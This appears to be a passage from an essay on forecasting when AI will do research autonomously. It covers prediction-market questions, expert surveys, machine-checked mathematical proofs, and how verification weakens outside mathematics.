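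Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* sets a much higher bar. Three judges will examine the top 20 AI papers of December 2026 and decide whether each was "primarily conducted by giving an AI agent a single high-level research goal". Traders gave this an 11% chance. The judges may not be able to tell from the finished papers alone, so they may need logs or honest accounts from the researchers.

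Benchmarks don't depend on authorship, but progress on them has also surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. However, the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed only five correct solutions, and solving such problems is a small part of research.

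### Correct results from an obvious AI

These methods can also miss capable systems, because a system may do excellent research that nobody would mistake for a human's. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where AI systems produced major results in 2026, many with proofs that a computer could check. The developers disclosed the AI's role, so judges had no origin to guess, and only the correctness of the proofs mattered.

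Some forecasting questions about mathematics also do not depend on whether judges can tell AI work from human work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The quoted wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

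Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also concerns Millennium Prize problems, but its rules are stricter. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The median forecast was August 2035. Human help could disqualify a correct proof, and a slow journal could delay resolution by years.

A machine-checked proof sets out every step in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each one follows from the axioms or earlier steps. An AI could write a proof so long and strange that every mathematician would recognise it as AI-written. This would give the AI a very low k-performance, but the program would still accept the proof, because style and reputation don't affect the check. This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives only an upper bound on the compute needed for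 competence. But it shows that an AI can become competent well before its work is indistinguishable from a human expert's, in which case a forecast based on the bound would be too late.

Machine checking has limits even in mathematics. The program checks the proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, a theorem about all objects with two contradictory properties is automatically true because no such objects exist. People must therefore check the definitions. They must also decide whether a theorem matters. Finally, a system's proof of a famous conjecture does not show that the system could have thought of the conjecture.

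Outside mathematics, checks become gradually weaker. Engineers can measure a new algorithm's speed by running it, without knowing who wrote it. Researchers can rerun a computational experiment to confirm its numbers, but if the original comparison was flawed, the rerun will repeat the flaw. Checking a laboratory finding requires new measurements, which may take months and can mislead by chance.

A good replication is much stronger evidence than a reviewer's approval. If a replication succeeds for 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, a success multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 16. An acceptance by the Automated Reviewer multiplied the odds that ICLR had accepted a 2025 paper by only 83/52, or about 1.6, and ICLR's decisions are an imperfect guide to whether papers are right.

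No program can verify that a historical interpretation is illuminating, that a new concept will prove useful or that a research programme deserves ten years of work. Experts have to judge these things, and they may not learn for a long time whether they were right. Hiding the author's identity can reduce prejudice in their judgements, but asking them to guess the author would not make those judgements more reliable.

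Progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress in these fields, because developers can use automatic checks in mathematics to train models as well as test them. A commenter on Barnett's post made a related argument in 2023, that code and mathematics would advance ahead of other domains because models can cheaply act and learn from the results. A forecaster who extends the 2026 results to history or field biology assumes that similar progress is possible where feedback is slow, expensive or disputed.
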